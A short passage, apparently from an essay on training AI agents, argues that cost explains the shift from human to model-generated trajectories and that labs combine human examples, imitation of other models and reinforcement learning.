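Cost explains why developers switched from human to model-generated trajectories better than it explains why they use RL. When models made trajectories cheap, several developers returned to imitation, as the cost explanation predicts. The teacher model's capability then limited how good the trained agents could become, as happened with SERA.

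Laboratories still seem to train models to imitate people where the models' own attempts are too poor to learn from, judging by the spending on experts' examples that Millidge describes. Many current agents therefore combine human examples, imitation of other models and reinforcement learning.
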